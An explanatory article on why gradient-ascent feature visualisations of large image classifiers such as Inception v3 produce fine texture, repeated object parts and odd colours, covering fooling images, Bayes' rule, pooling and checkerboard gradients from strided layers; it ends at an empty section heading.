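# Why gradient-ascent visualisations of large image networks look unrealistic, and what input size has to do with it

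## What gradient-ascent visualisation does and how its pictures fail

Gradient-ascent visualisation is a way to find out what a trained image network responds to. A program starts from an arbitrary image, usually random noise, and changes the pixels little by little to raise the output of one chosen part of the network. The final image is a candidate for what that part detects. Researchers also call this method activation maximisation, or feature visualisation by optimisation. On networks that take small greyscale images of digits, the result can look something like a digit. On large networks that take colour photographs, the plain method produces coloured static with a fine repeating texture, and the network may still give that static a very high score for a class such as "bell pepper".

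### Classifiers, units and logits

An image classifier takes in a colour image as three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and outputs one score per class. Most of the layers in between are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image or the previous layer's output and record how strongly each filter matches at each position. The map of one filter's responses is called a channel, and a single position in that map is a neuron. The word "unit" can mean either. A filter's weights determine what it matches, and training adjusts these numbers until the scores fit the labels of the training photographs. The network used in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

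The raw score for a class is its logit. A final function, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. A search for a picture of a class can maximise either number, but it can raise the probability just by lowering the logits of other classes. Suppose there are only two classes, both with a logit of 5, so that each has a probability of 50%. If the search lowers the other class's logit to 0, the target's probability rises to 99.3% although its own logit has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues maximised logits for this reason, and their pictures were less distinct when they tried probabilities. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures from logits, but they say the reason may simply be that the softmax is harder to optimise through. Nguyen, Yosinski and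 Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out a drawback of maximising logits. An image with a high "hartebeest" logit is likely to have a high "impala" logit too, since the two antelopes look alike, so the picture may miss what is particular to the hartebeest.

### One run from noise

Here x is the image, written as a list of d values, and a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, which may be a logit. The input gradient ∂a/∂x is a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the activation changes as the corresponding input value changes. If the entry for the red value of some pixel is 0.02, then raising that value by 0.1 raises the activation by about 0.002. This figure is approximate because the network is not linear. The gradient gives a linear approximation to the network around the current image, and it changes when the image changes. Backpropagation,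 which is also used in training, computes all d entries in one backward pass through the layers.

Gradient ascent then repeats a single update:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size, a small number chosen by trial. The weights stay fixed at their trained values, and only the image changes. As long as the flat approximation holds, one update raises the activation by about η times the sum of the squared gradient entries. Every non-zero entry adds to that sum, including the entries for pixels far from anything that looks like an object. As a result, even when part of the picture already shows the main object, the remaining pixels keep shifting into patterns that each raise the activation a little, as Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) noticed in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*.

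Nguyen and colleagues show the first and last images of such a run on CaffeNet, a version of the early ImageNet classifier AlexNet, with the "bell pepper" output as the target. The first image consists of random values. A forward pass through the network gives the image's bell-pepper score, a backward pass gives the gradient of that score, and the program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, which raises the score slightly. The program repeats this cycle until the activation reaches a set level or the allotted steps run out. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), for instance, allows up to 1000 steps per picture. At the end of the CaffeNet run, the bell-pepper unit is highly active and the network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only dense, fine-grained texture.

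This search achieved its only goal, a high activation. Olah and colleagues report that noise remains even when the step size is carefully tuned. They add that longer runs bring out some of what the unit detects, but the fine patterns still dominate the image.

### Fine patterns, repeated parts and odd colours

Spatial frequency describes what goes wrong more exactly than the word "noise" does. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles it has across the image. In a photograph of a beach, the change from pale sky at the top to dark sand at the bottom is less than one full cycle. A picket fence along the dunes might have forty cycles, and the grains of sand have far more. Any image is a sum of striped waves, each with its own frequency, direction, position and amplitude (strength). The image's Fourier spectrum shows the amplitude at each frequency.

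Photographs have a characteristic spectrum. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), an analysis of the faults in computer-generated images, gives it as an approximate power law, in which amplitude falls in proportion to 1/f^α as the frequency f rises. The exponent α is usually close to 1. A wave with 100 cycles across the picture then has roughly a fiftieth of the amplitude of a wave with 2 cycles. In a row of 299 pixels the finest possible pattern switches between light and dark at every pixel, which makes about 149 cycles, and a photograph contains very little of it. (Some writers, Yosinski and colleagues among them, attach the label "1/f" to the power spectrum. Power is the square of amplitude, so an amplitude that falls as 1/f means a power that falls as 1/f².)

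Pictures from unconstrained gradient ascent have a great deal of variation at high frequencies. This is their most conspicuous fault, and the one most papers mean by "artefacts". Zhu and Cangelosi trace it to the input gradient, which often has large components in high-frequency directions, so each update adds more fine texture. The gradient has these components partly because of how the network's layers pass it back to the pixels.

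The pictures can also repeat parts of an object without an overall layout. Even after experimenters suppress the fine texture, a picture for "bell pepper" may show several pieces of shiny green skin scattered over the frame and no whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network learned the shape of the whole vegetable or only the local features that distinguish it from other classes. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that a search that alters pixels one by one can add another patch of skin more easily than it can arrange the patches it has.

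There is fairly good evidence that this fault does not depend on the spectrum. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested MACO, a method that holds the amplitudes at those of a typical photograph and lets the search change only the positions of the waves, so its pictures have the right amount of fine detail from the start. MACO still produced highly repetitive pictures on ResNet50, a convolutional network, and on a large vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. *VITAL* promotes a competing method, which is a reason for some caution, but the survey's scattered peppers support the same conclusion. The fault also depends on the network. When Zhu and Cangelosi ran one procedure on several classifiers, the small network MobileNet tended to give clusters of ladybirds or butterflies, whereas the larger Inception v3 gave more coherent pictures.

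Gradient ascent can give individual pixels extreme colours that are rare in photographs, and can tint whole regions in ways that no real object of the class is coloured. In photographs the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, but plain gradient ascent does not enforce this. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, compared searches with and without colour. They used a network that predicts human brain activity from the features of a video model, and searched for images that would raise its prediction for a brain region that responds to faces. Both searches produced face-like features, but the colour image also had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture that the grey one lacked. The predicted activation was 0.343 for the colour image and 0.339 for the grey one, so the extra colour and texture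 made almost no difference to it. The comparison covers a single brain region and a model far from an ordinary classifier, but it shows odd colours and fine patterns appearing together when the search can use three channels.

Yosinski and colleagues had already named all three faults in 2015, as "hacks" that happen to produce high activations. An adversarial example is a real image changed so slightly that a person sees the same thing, but the network gives a different answer. In one case, a network classified an altered photograph of a school bus as an "ostrich". A fooling image, such as the bell-pepper static, means nothing to a person, but the network assigns it to a class with high confidence. The same gradient ascent can produce either kind, depending on whether it starts from a photograph or from noise. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how well directions inside a network match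 human concepts, describes the fine patterns from naive optimisation as similar to those in adversarial examples. Such a pattern can be too faint to notice on top of a photograph, but a picture that started as noise has no recognisable object beneath the pattern.

### From digits to photographs

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They tried it on small images, using hidden units of networks that had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits and tiny patches of natural scenes. Some of the digit pictures resembled what they called pseudo-digits, and most of the nine random starts for a given unit led to roughly the same pattern. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet classifiers, adding a penalty on large pixel values, and obtained images in which aspects of the class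 were recognisable. Two years later Yosinski and colleagues combined several such constraints, including blurring, and got clearer pictures that they still considered far from photographic. Olah and colleagues (2017) arranged the known remedies on a scale from no constraint to a separately trained model of realistic images, and showed how much the search improves when it adjusts waves instead of pixels.

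The faults persist in newer networks. Görgün and colleagues found in 2025 that pictures became harder to interpret as the networks grew larger. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator rather than a classifier. They searched over the compressed code from which the model builds its images, with several of the standard remedies available. The search collapsed into high-frequency noise on every channel they tested unless it started from an image that the model had already steered towards the target feature.

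### 784 values and 268,203

The early successes came from digits and the conspicuous failures from photographs, which suggests that input size might matter. MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28×28 pixels, so a network for it takes 28 × 28 × 1 = 784 values. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from 2015, takes colour images of 299×299 pixels, or 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. That is about 342 times as many values, because each image has about 114 times as many pixels and three values per pixel instead of one.

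| | MNIST digit | Inception v3 input |
|---|---|---|
| Width × height | 28 × 28 | 299 × 299 |
| Values per pixel | 1 (grey) | 3 (red, green, blue) |
| Input dimension d | 784 | 268,203 |

The two cases differ in more than input size. A digit is a few pale strokes on a plain background, whereas an ImageNet photograph may show a dog on a lawn in evening light. The networks built for the two tasks also differ in depth and design.

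The figure 299 is one network's input size, not a threshold. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, built a model of brain responses on top of Inception v3 and optimised 500×500-pixel pictures for it, shrinking each to 299×299 before it entered the network. Yosinski and colleagues described all three faults using inputs of 227×227 colour pixels, or 154,587 values. Erhan and colleagues met a different problem at much smaller sizes. When they enlarged their natural-scene patches from 12×12 to 20×20 pixels, the search no longer converged on a single solution, which they attributed to the greater complexity of the images. A 20×20 patch has 400 values, about half as many as an MNIST digit.

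## Why a high activation does not require a realistic image

Whatever its input size, an image network returns a score for every array of numbers that fits its input. Inception v3 has a "bell pepper" logit for photographs of peppers, and it also has one for a page of text, a solid pink square and television static. Gradient ascent searches over all of these arrays for

x* = argmax a(x),

the input with the highest activation. Nothing in this expression depends on whether x looks like a photograph. A realistic picture would come out only if realistic images happened to have the highest scores of all, and training gives little reason to expect that.

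### What training constrains

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log p(correct label | photograph) over the training set. A photograph adds 0.105 to the sum behind this average if its correct label has a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The training set contains no static, so static adds nothing to the sum. Two networks could produce the same outputs for every photograph and opposite outputs for the same square of static, and their training loss would be identical.

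The network scores images unlike the training photographs with the same filters, so those scores still depend on the patterns that separated the classes in training. To separate peppers from the other 999 classes, a network needs some pattern that peppers have and the others lack, such as glossy green skin with a white highlight. It does not need to represent how many peppers fit in a frame, or that a pepper has a stalk at only one end. An image can therefore contain many of the patterns that distinguish a class without looking like a realistic picture of it.

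### The missing factor p(image)

Two probabilities are easy to confuse here. With y for the class, p(y | x) is the probability that an image x, already given, belongs to class y. This is what a classifier estimates. The other, p(x | y), is the probability of getting the image x when drawing a picture from class y, and it is high only for images that resemble real pictures of that class. Bayes' rule connects them:

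p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

The denominator p(y) is the overall share of the class and is the same for every image. The factor p(x) is the likelihood of the image under the natural-image distribution, whatever it shows. A classifier estimates p(y | x) but not p(x).

Suppose, as an invented example, that p(y | x) is 0.87 for a photograph of a pepper and 0.9999 for a square of static. A search that maximises only p(y | x) would select the static over the photograph, because its value is 1.15 times as high. Suppose also that the photograph is a billion times as likely as the static under the natural-image distribution, which is probably a large underestimate. Then p(x | y) is about 870 million times as high for the photograph as for the static.

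In logarithms the product becomes a sum, and the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues uses this to write down an update that would take realism into account:

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(y | x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise

ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes. The first term raises the class probability, the second moves the image towards more likely images, and the random noise makes the results vary between runs. Plain gradient ascent on the log-probability of a class sets both ε₂ and the noise to zero.

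Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on large pixel values can be read as a crude substitute for log p(x). They subtracted λ‖x‖², a constant times the sum of the squared pixel values, measured from the average training image. Up to an additive constant, −λ‖x‖² is the logarithm of a bell-shaped distribution in which every pixel value varies independently. This distribution makes a photograph and a square of static equally likely if they have the same sum of squares, so the penalty limits extreme values without favouring realistic images. A separately trained image generator can provide a much better p(x).

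The missing factor explains why an unrealistic image can produce the highest activation. It does not explain why that image has fine texture and repeated parts rather than other unrealistic features, so those faults need a separate explanation.

### Fooling images on ImageNet networks

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a version of AlexNet would classify with high confidence. They had "hoped the resultant images would be recognizable". Two of their three searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each of the 1000 classes. It then picks one of these images, makes a randomly changed copy, and replaces the stored image for any class where the network gives the copy a higher probability.

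The first search altered the colour values of individual pixels in a 256×256 image, which produced static. The second altered a small pattern-generating network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Changing that network alters many pixels together, so the images have smooth shapes, symmetry and repetition. The third search used gradient ascent on the softmax probability, starting from the average training image plus a little noise.

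| Images | AlexNet's confidence |
|---|---|
| Evolved pixel by pixel, 20,000 generations | median 21.59% |
| Evolved through a pattern-generating network, 5,000 generations | median 88.11% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.99%, the stopping point |
| Real validation photographs | median 60.3% |
| Real photographs classified correctly | median 86.7% |

Even the pixel-by-pixel search, the least successful, reached at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. The evolved patterns scored about as high as correctly classified photographs, although a person who did not know the class would not have named it from the image. Many did contain a cue to the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". The same encoding can also produce recognisable objects. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already bred some with it by choosing the images they liked, and AlexNet's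 top label for those was often related to the name the breeder had given.

The evolutionary algorithm that produced these images never computes an input gradient, so the fine patterns that a backward pass adds cannot be why the images look unrealistic. An objective without p(x) is enough to produce unrealistic images.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the images worked only on the network they were evolved for. They trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights. On average, 64.4% of the images evolved for one had the same top label on the other, but only 6.1% had at least 99% confidence on both, so the extreme confidence is mostly particular to one network. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, an early member of the Inception family, the labels matched for 20.7% of the images in one direction and 17.3% in the other. Chance agreement among 1000 classes would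 be far lower, so the networks must respond to some of the same patterns, presumably because they learned from the same photographs.

The experimenters tried training a network to reject such images. They added a 1001st class to ImageNet, filled it with 9000 fooling images and trained a new network. When they evolved new images to fool it, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images into the fooling class. It had learned to recognise the pattern generator's style, which is a much narrower task than learning what photographs look like.

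### Logits and probabilities

The argument from Bayes' rule concerns class probabilities, whereas most visualisations maximise logits. Neither quantity measures realism, but a search can exploit them in different ways. Writing a_c for the logit of class c and p_c for its probability, the gradient of the log-probability is

∂log p_c/∂x = (1 − p_c) ∂a_c/∂x − Σ p_j ∂a_j/∂x,

where the sum runs over all the other classes j. At the start of a search, suppose that all 1000 classes have a probability of 0.001. The target's own gradient then has a weight of 0.999, and the gradients of the 999 rivals, which enter with a minus sign, also have weights that add up to 0.999. Half of the total weight goes to removing evidence for other classes. Later the rivals are less equal. If the target "hartebeest" is at 5% and "impala" is at 90%, suppressing the impala evidence has a weight of 0.90, against 0.95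 for adding hartebeest evidence. A pattern that disrupts the features of an impala can therefore raise the probability while drawing nothing that belongs to a hartebeest.

The rival explanation is that the softmax is simply hard to optimise through. The gradient of the raw probability is p_c times the expression above, so when p_c is 0.001, it is a thousand times smaller than the gradient of the log-probability. Maximising the log-probability avoids this problem. *Feature Visualization* reports trying this through an equivalent formula, called LogSumExp, but the results seemed no better than with raw probabilities. This is weak evidence against the rival explanation, because it is an impression from practice rather than a measured comparison, and both gradients still shrink towards zero as p_c approaches 1.

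An image can produce a high logit for a class without producing a high probability. Adding 10 to all 1000 logits leaves every probability unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not fix the general level of the logits. A search can therefore raise the "bell pepper" logit with a pattern that raises every logit together, without making the network more certain that it sees a pepper. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) reports a milder form of this problem in images that maximised the "grocery store" output before the softmax. For some of them, the network's first choice was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second. Many of the training photographs of grocery stores showed rows of fruit, so the images matched the class but did not distinguish it from the fruit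 classes.

The choice of objective matters less when something else makes the image realistic. *Feature Visualization* notes that probabilities become a principled objective when combined with a strong image model. This agrees with Bayes' rule, which multiplies p(x) by p(y | x).

### Why parts repeat

The last steps of Inception v3 allow an image to reach a higher activation by repeating a pattern. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced the network, lists a final grid of 8×8 positions with 2048 channels at each. A pooling step then reduces the grid to 2048 numbers, and a linear layer turns these into logits. *Human Semantic Parsing for Person Re-identification* (2018), which builds on the same network, describes the pooling as an average over the whole grid.

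An average followed by a weighted sum can be rearranged, as Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed for networks of this type. Let f_k(p) be the output of channel k at grid position p, and let w_k be the weight from that channel to the class. The evidence for the class at position p is e(p) = Σ w_k f_k(p), summed over the 2048 channels. Apart from a constant, the logit is then

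a = (1/64) Σ e(p),

summed over the 64 positions. Suppose that a patch of pepper skin gives evidence of 40 at any position it occupies, that background gives 0, and that all 999 rival logits stay at 0.

| Picture | Positions with evidence | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole pepper | 12 | 7.5 | 64% |
| The same 12 patches, scattered | 12 | 7.5 | 64% |
| Twice as much pepper skin | 24 | 15 | 99.97% |
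| Pepper skin everywhere | 64 | 40 | almost 100% |

Scattering the patches does not lower the logit, and each further position covered with skin adds 40/64 = 0.625 to it. The whole pepper is already a good picture of the class, but gradient ascent keeps adding skin because the empty background is the easiest place to raise the logit further.

The example makes an important simplification by treating the evidence at a position as depending only on the patch there. In a network as deep as Inception v3, each grid position receives information from a large area of the image, so the evidence for pepper skin could fall when the surroundings are wrong. The layers before the final average may therefore be sensitive to layout, even though the average itself ignores it.

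Experiments are therefore needed to show how far real networks ignore layout. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks for which the simplification holds exactly. Their BagNets compute class evidence separately for each small patch and average it. For such a network, an image of five loose wheels contains more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle does. With patches of 33×33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a 224×224 image, the top five answers included the correct class 87.6% of the time. Patches of 17×17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet. A network can evidently classify ImageNet quite well without using overall shape, so training on it puts little pressure on a network to learn layout.

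Ordinary networks depend on the arrangement of an image's parts more than BagNets do, but less than people do. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis program, which keeps the local patterns but destroys their arrangement. The accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet classifier, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found the scrambled images much harder to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also masked parts of photographs, one at a time and all together. For VGG-16, the separate effects added up to nearly the combined effect when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts, so Inception v3 probably depends on layout more than VGG-16 does.

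Averaging cannot be the only cause of repetition either, because CaffeNet, which produced the scattered bell peppers, ends in fully connected layers. These have a separate weight for each position, so they could respond more strongly to an object that is whole and central. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* gives a cause that applies to any architecture. When the target is "ostrich", one gradient step both strengthens the ostriches already in the picture and starts new fragments of ostrich elsewhere, and the gradient provides no way to separate these effects. Consistent with this, Nguyen and colleagues got far fewer duplicates when they started with a blurry central object and then changed the central pixels more than the edges.

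Repeated elements do raise the score, at least a little. In the fooling-image experiments, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from evolved patterns by hand. AlexNet's confidence dropped slightly in many images, which suggests that the repetition was not just a by-product of the pattern generator. The small drop is also consistent with how softmax works, since further evidence can barely raise a probability that is already close to 100%.

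Replacing the average over positions with a maximum would be a better test. Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet both ways and found similar accuracy, with top-five errors of 13.2% for the average and 13.9% for the maximum. With a maximum, only the strongest position in each channel counts, so a second, equally strong copy of a pattern adds nothing. If averaging is a major cause of repetition, gradient-ascent pictures from the maximum version should contain fewer copies.

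Mixed colours have a related cause. Peppers may be red, green or yellow, and the "bell pepper" unit responds to all of them. A search that starts from noise can produce a red pepper in one corner and a green one in another, because the objective does not require a single colour. Nguyen and colleagues grouped the training photographs of a class by similarity and started each search from the average of 15 similar photographs. The resulting pictures had more natural colours and a more coherent layout, and each showed one type of pepper.

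### Are the fine patterns noise?

The fine texture might be a meaningless accident of how the network responds to inputs it wasn't trained on, or it might be an exaggerated version of something the network uses to recognise real photographs. Most experiments on this question use adversarial examples, whose faint patterns also come from input gradients.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues for the second view. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is clearly positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary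 training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

To find out whether such features exist, they built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. For example, they took a photograph of a dog and changed the pixels very slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then stored the image with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. If the slight changes were noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

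| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes. In the last row of the table, every dog was labelled "cat", and every other class likewise had one fixed replacement label. A network that learned from visible shapes would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from something in the slight changes that also occurs in real photographs. The result held for networks of a different design from the one that produced the changes.

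Ilyas and colleagues report two objections from other researchers. Gabriel Goh found that in the random version a little visible information leaks into the new labels and accounts for a small part of the accuracy. This objection doesn't apply to the fixed version, where the visible shapes point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn anything general, so at least some of these patterns are not useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful non-robust features exist and are one source of the problem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives a later rival account in its title. Superposition means that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, so the features overlap. On such an account, a small change to the image could change the network's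 output through interference between features, even if the pattern itself predicts nothing in the data.

The word "imperceptible" also needs some care, because people can evidently see some of what drives the networks when asked to look for it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these results, describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images.

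The relabelling experiment implies that some of the fine texture in gradient-ascent pictures may show features the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues say that methods which force explanations to look natural hide such features. But their result does not necessarily apply to pictures grown from noise, because their patterns were faint changes to photographs, whereas gradient ascent amplifies a pattern for hundreds of steps. A texture that is useful evidence at the strength found in photographs may end up stronger than in any photograph.

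Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features by how easily a small change can reverse them, which leaves open whether they are fine patterns, with high spatial frequency. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) studied frequency directly in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs, leaving only fine detail too faint to see without rescaling. A network trained and tested on these images chose the correct class out of 1000 more than 50% of the time. With the high frequencies removed instead, which reduced the photographs to blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

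The fine detail in photographs therefore contains a lot of information about the class. But these networks had nothing else to learn from, so the experiment does not show that a network trained on ordinary photographs relies on that detail. Another result in the same paper suggests that such a network could largely do without it. A network whose input filter removed detail finer than about 22 cycles across the image in each direction still reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the unfiltered network.

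Yin and colleagues also tested ordinary networks by adding one striped wave at a time to validation photographs and recording the error rate. All but the lowest frequencies caused many errors. A wave can disturb a network that never uses it as evidence, so this experiment measures sensitivity rather than use. But gradient ascent depends on sensitivity, because the search follows any direction in which the score changes quickly.

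They also found that adversarial changes to an ordinary network are spread about evenly over all frequencies, so the changes contain a much larger share of fine detail than photographs do, but not only fine detail. They expect that an adversary restricted to low frequencies would also find errors easily. By the same reasoning, a visualisation method that only suppresses fine patterns should still allow many smooth but unrealistic images with high scores. The evolved patterns that fooled AlexNet were often of this kind.

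Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity by splitting the input gradient into frequencies. Networks were consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Ilyas and colleagues would predict the effect of the dataset. The effect of architecture is harder to interpret. Different designs may learn different features from the same photographs, or their layers may add patterns to the gradient that don't correspond to anything in the photographs.

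## How striding and pooling put fine patterns into the gradient

Inception v3 shrinks a 299×299 image to an 8×8 grid before it computes the class scores. To compute the input gradient, backpropagation starts from the chosen unit and expands a small grid of gradient values, layer by layer, until every pixel has a value for each colour. The layers that shrink the image on the way forward add fine patterns to the gradient on the way back. Much of this patterning comes from the design of the layers, and it occurs even in a network with random weights.

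### Backwards through a strided convolution

Take a row of pixel values v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, and a filter with three weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between one output and the next. With a stride of 2, the first output is w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, the second is w₁v₃ + w₂v₄ + w₃v₅, and the third begins at v₅. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the gradients at these outputs, meaning the rates at which the activation changes as each output changes. A pixel affects the activation through every output it contributes to. The fourth pixel contributes only to the second output, while the fifth contributes to the second and the third:

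∂a/∂v₄ = w₂g₂

∂a/∂v₅ = w₃g₂ + w₁g₃

The backward pass places a copy of the filter for each output, scales it by that output's gradient, and adds the copies where they overlap. This operation is a transposed convolution, which some image generators also use to enlarge a small grid into a picture. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced grid patterns in generated pictures to transposed convolution and pointed out that the gradient of any convolutional layer goes through the same operation.

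With a filter width of 3 and a stride of 2, the copies of the filter overlap unevenly. If all the weights and output gradients are 1, the pixel gradients away from the edges alternate between 1 and 2. In an image, this happens along both axes and the counts multiply. A quarter of the pixels lie in one window, half lie in two and a quarter lie in four, so some pixels receive four times the gradient of others regardless of the image's content. The result resembles a checkerboard. Uneven overlap occurs whenever the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride.

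*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) describes the same operation as two steps, which makes the effect on spatial frequency easier to see. The backward pass first inserts zeros between the output gradients, then slides the filter over the result. A row of ones becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant 0.5 plus an alternation of ±0.5 at the highest frequency the grid can hold. A filter with three equal weights of 1 triples the constant but leaves the alternation at the same strength, giving 1.5 ± 0.5, or 1, 2, 1, 2 again.

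Some filters cancel the alternation completely. For a constant output gradient, pixels in one window receive w₂ and pixels in two windows receive w₁ + w₃, so the alternation vanishes if w₂ = w₁ + w₃, as with the weights 1, 2, 1. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020) state in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* that, in general, the filter must be another filter convolved with a block of equal weights as wide as the stride. They argue that trained filters will not meet this condition exactly.

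A small network with four stride-2 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, demonstrates the problem. A constant gradient passed back through its second layer came out as a checkerboard. Adding a fixed smoothing layer before each strided convolution removed the pattern, and test accuracy rose from 58.5% to 64.5% or 67.1%, depending on how a constant term in the smoothing layer was handled. The checkerboard was evidently not necessary for classifying images. But the smoothing layer also changes the forward pass, so cleaner gradients may not be the reason for the higher accuracy.

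The gradient can be uneven even when every pixel lies in the same number of windows. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt et al., 2024) gives an example with a 2×2 filter and a stride of 2, so that every pixel lies in exactly one window. The filter's weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the input is a 16×16 image of ones. The gradient of the summed outputs is 1 at three pixels in each 2×2 block and −1 at the fourth. The filter multiplies each pixel by only one of its four weights, so any difference between the weights repeats across the whole image.

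### Five reductions in Inception v3

The layer table in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* shows five places where the grid roughly halves. Each is consistent with a window three positions wide that moves two at a time. For example, a grid 299 positions wide shrinks to (299 − 3)/2 + 1 = 149. The last two columns of the table below convert the alternation from each step into input pixels.

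| Reduction | Operation | Period in pixels | Cycles across the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 → 149 | convolution (first layer) | 2 | about 149 |
| 147 → 73 | pooling | 4 | about 75 |
| 71 → 35 | convolution | 8 | about 37 |
| 35 → 17 | pooling and convolution side by side | 16 | about 19 |
| 17 → 8 | pooling and convolution side by side | 32 | about 9 |

(The paper heads this table "Inception-v2", but version 3 has the same grid sizes. Widely used software versions replace the convolution at 71 → 35 with max-pooling.)

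The patterns compound when strided layers are stacked. Suppose two of these strided convolutions follow directly on each other, again with all weights equal to 1. The deeper one turns a constant gradient into 1, 2, 1, 2 along a row. The one below it adds together copies of its filter scaled by those values, so the pixel gradients become 1, 3, 2, 3 and then repeat. This sequence keeps the two-pixel alternation and adds a four-pixel pattern. With three layers the sequence is 1, 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, which repeats every eight pixels, and in two dimensions the largest gradient is 25 times the smallest.

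Real networks are less extreme because the stride-1 convolutions between their reductions smooth the gradient. A stride-1 filter with three equal weights turns 1, 2, 1, 2 into 4, 5, 4, 5, which lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.25. Odena and colleagues found such layers quite effective at damping checkerboards in generated images, although some of the pattern can remain.

In Inception v3, the finest pattern comes from the first layer, which is the last step of the backward pass, so no stride-1 layer can smooth its two-pixel alternation before it reaches the image. To save computation, the network starts with three 3×3 filters instead of the traditional 7×7 filter. At a stride of 2, a 7-wide filter covers each pixel three or four times along a row, which is much more even than the once or twice of a 3-wide filter. The smaller filters may therefore have made the alternation worse, though a direct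 comparison would have to confirm it.

An experiment with image generators supports the idea that the first layer matters. In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns to make pictures by using the input gradient of a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. The discriminator's gradient therefore shapes the pictures somewhat as a classifier's gradient does in activation maximisation. Odena and colleagues used a generator that had no bias of its own for or against checkerboards. It produced strong patterns that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, but only very mild patterns when the discriminator had an ordinary first layer.

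Gradient ascent makes the problem worse because the windows stay in the same places at every step, so the same pixels keep receiving the larger updates. If each step adds 0.01 to pixels in one window and 0.04 to pixels in four windows, their values differ by 3 after 100 steps. Moving the image by a few pixels between steps cancels part of the pattern, which is why random shifts became a standard remedy.

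### Small networks for digits

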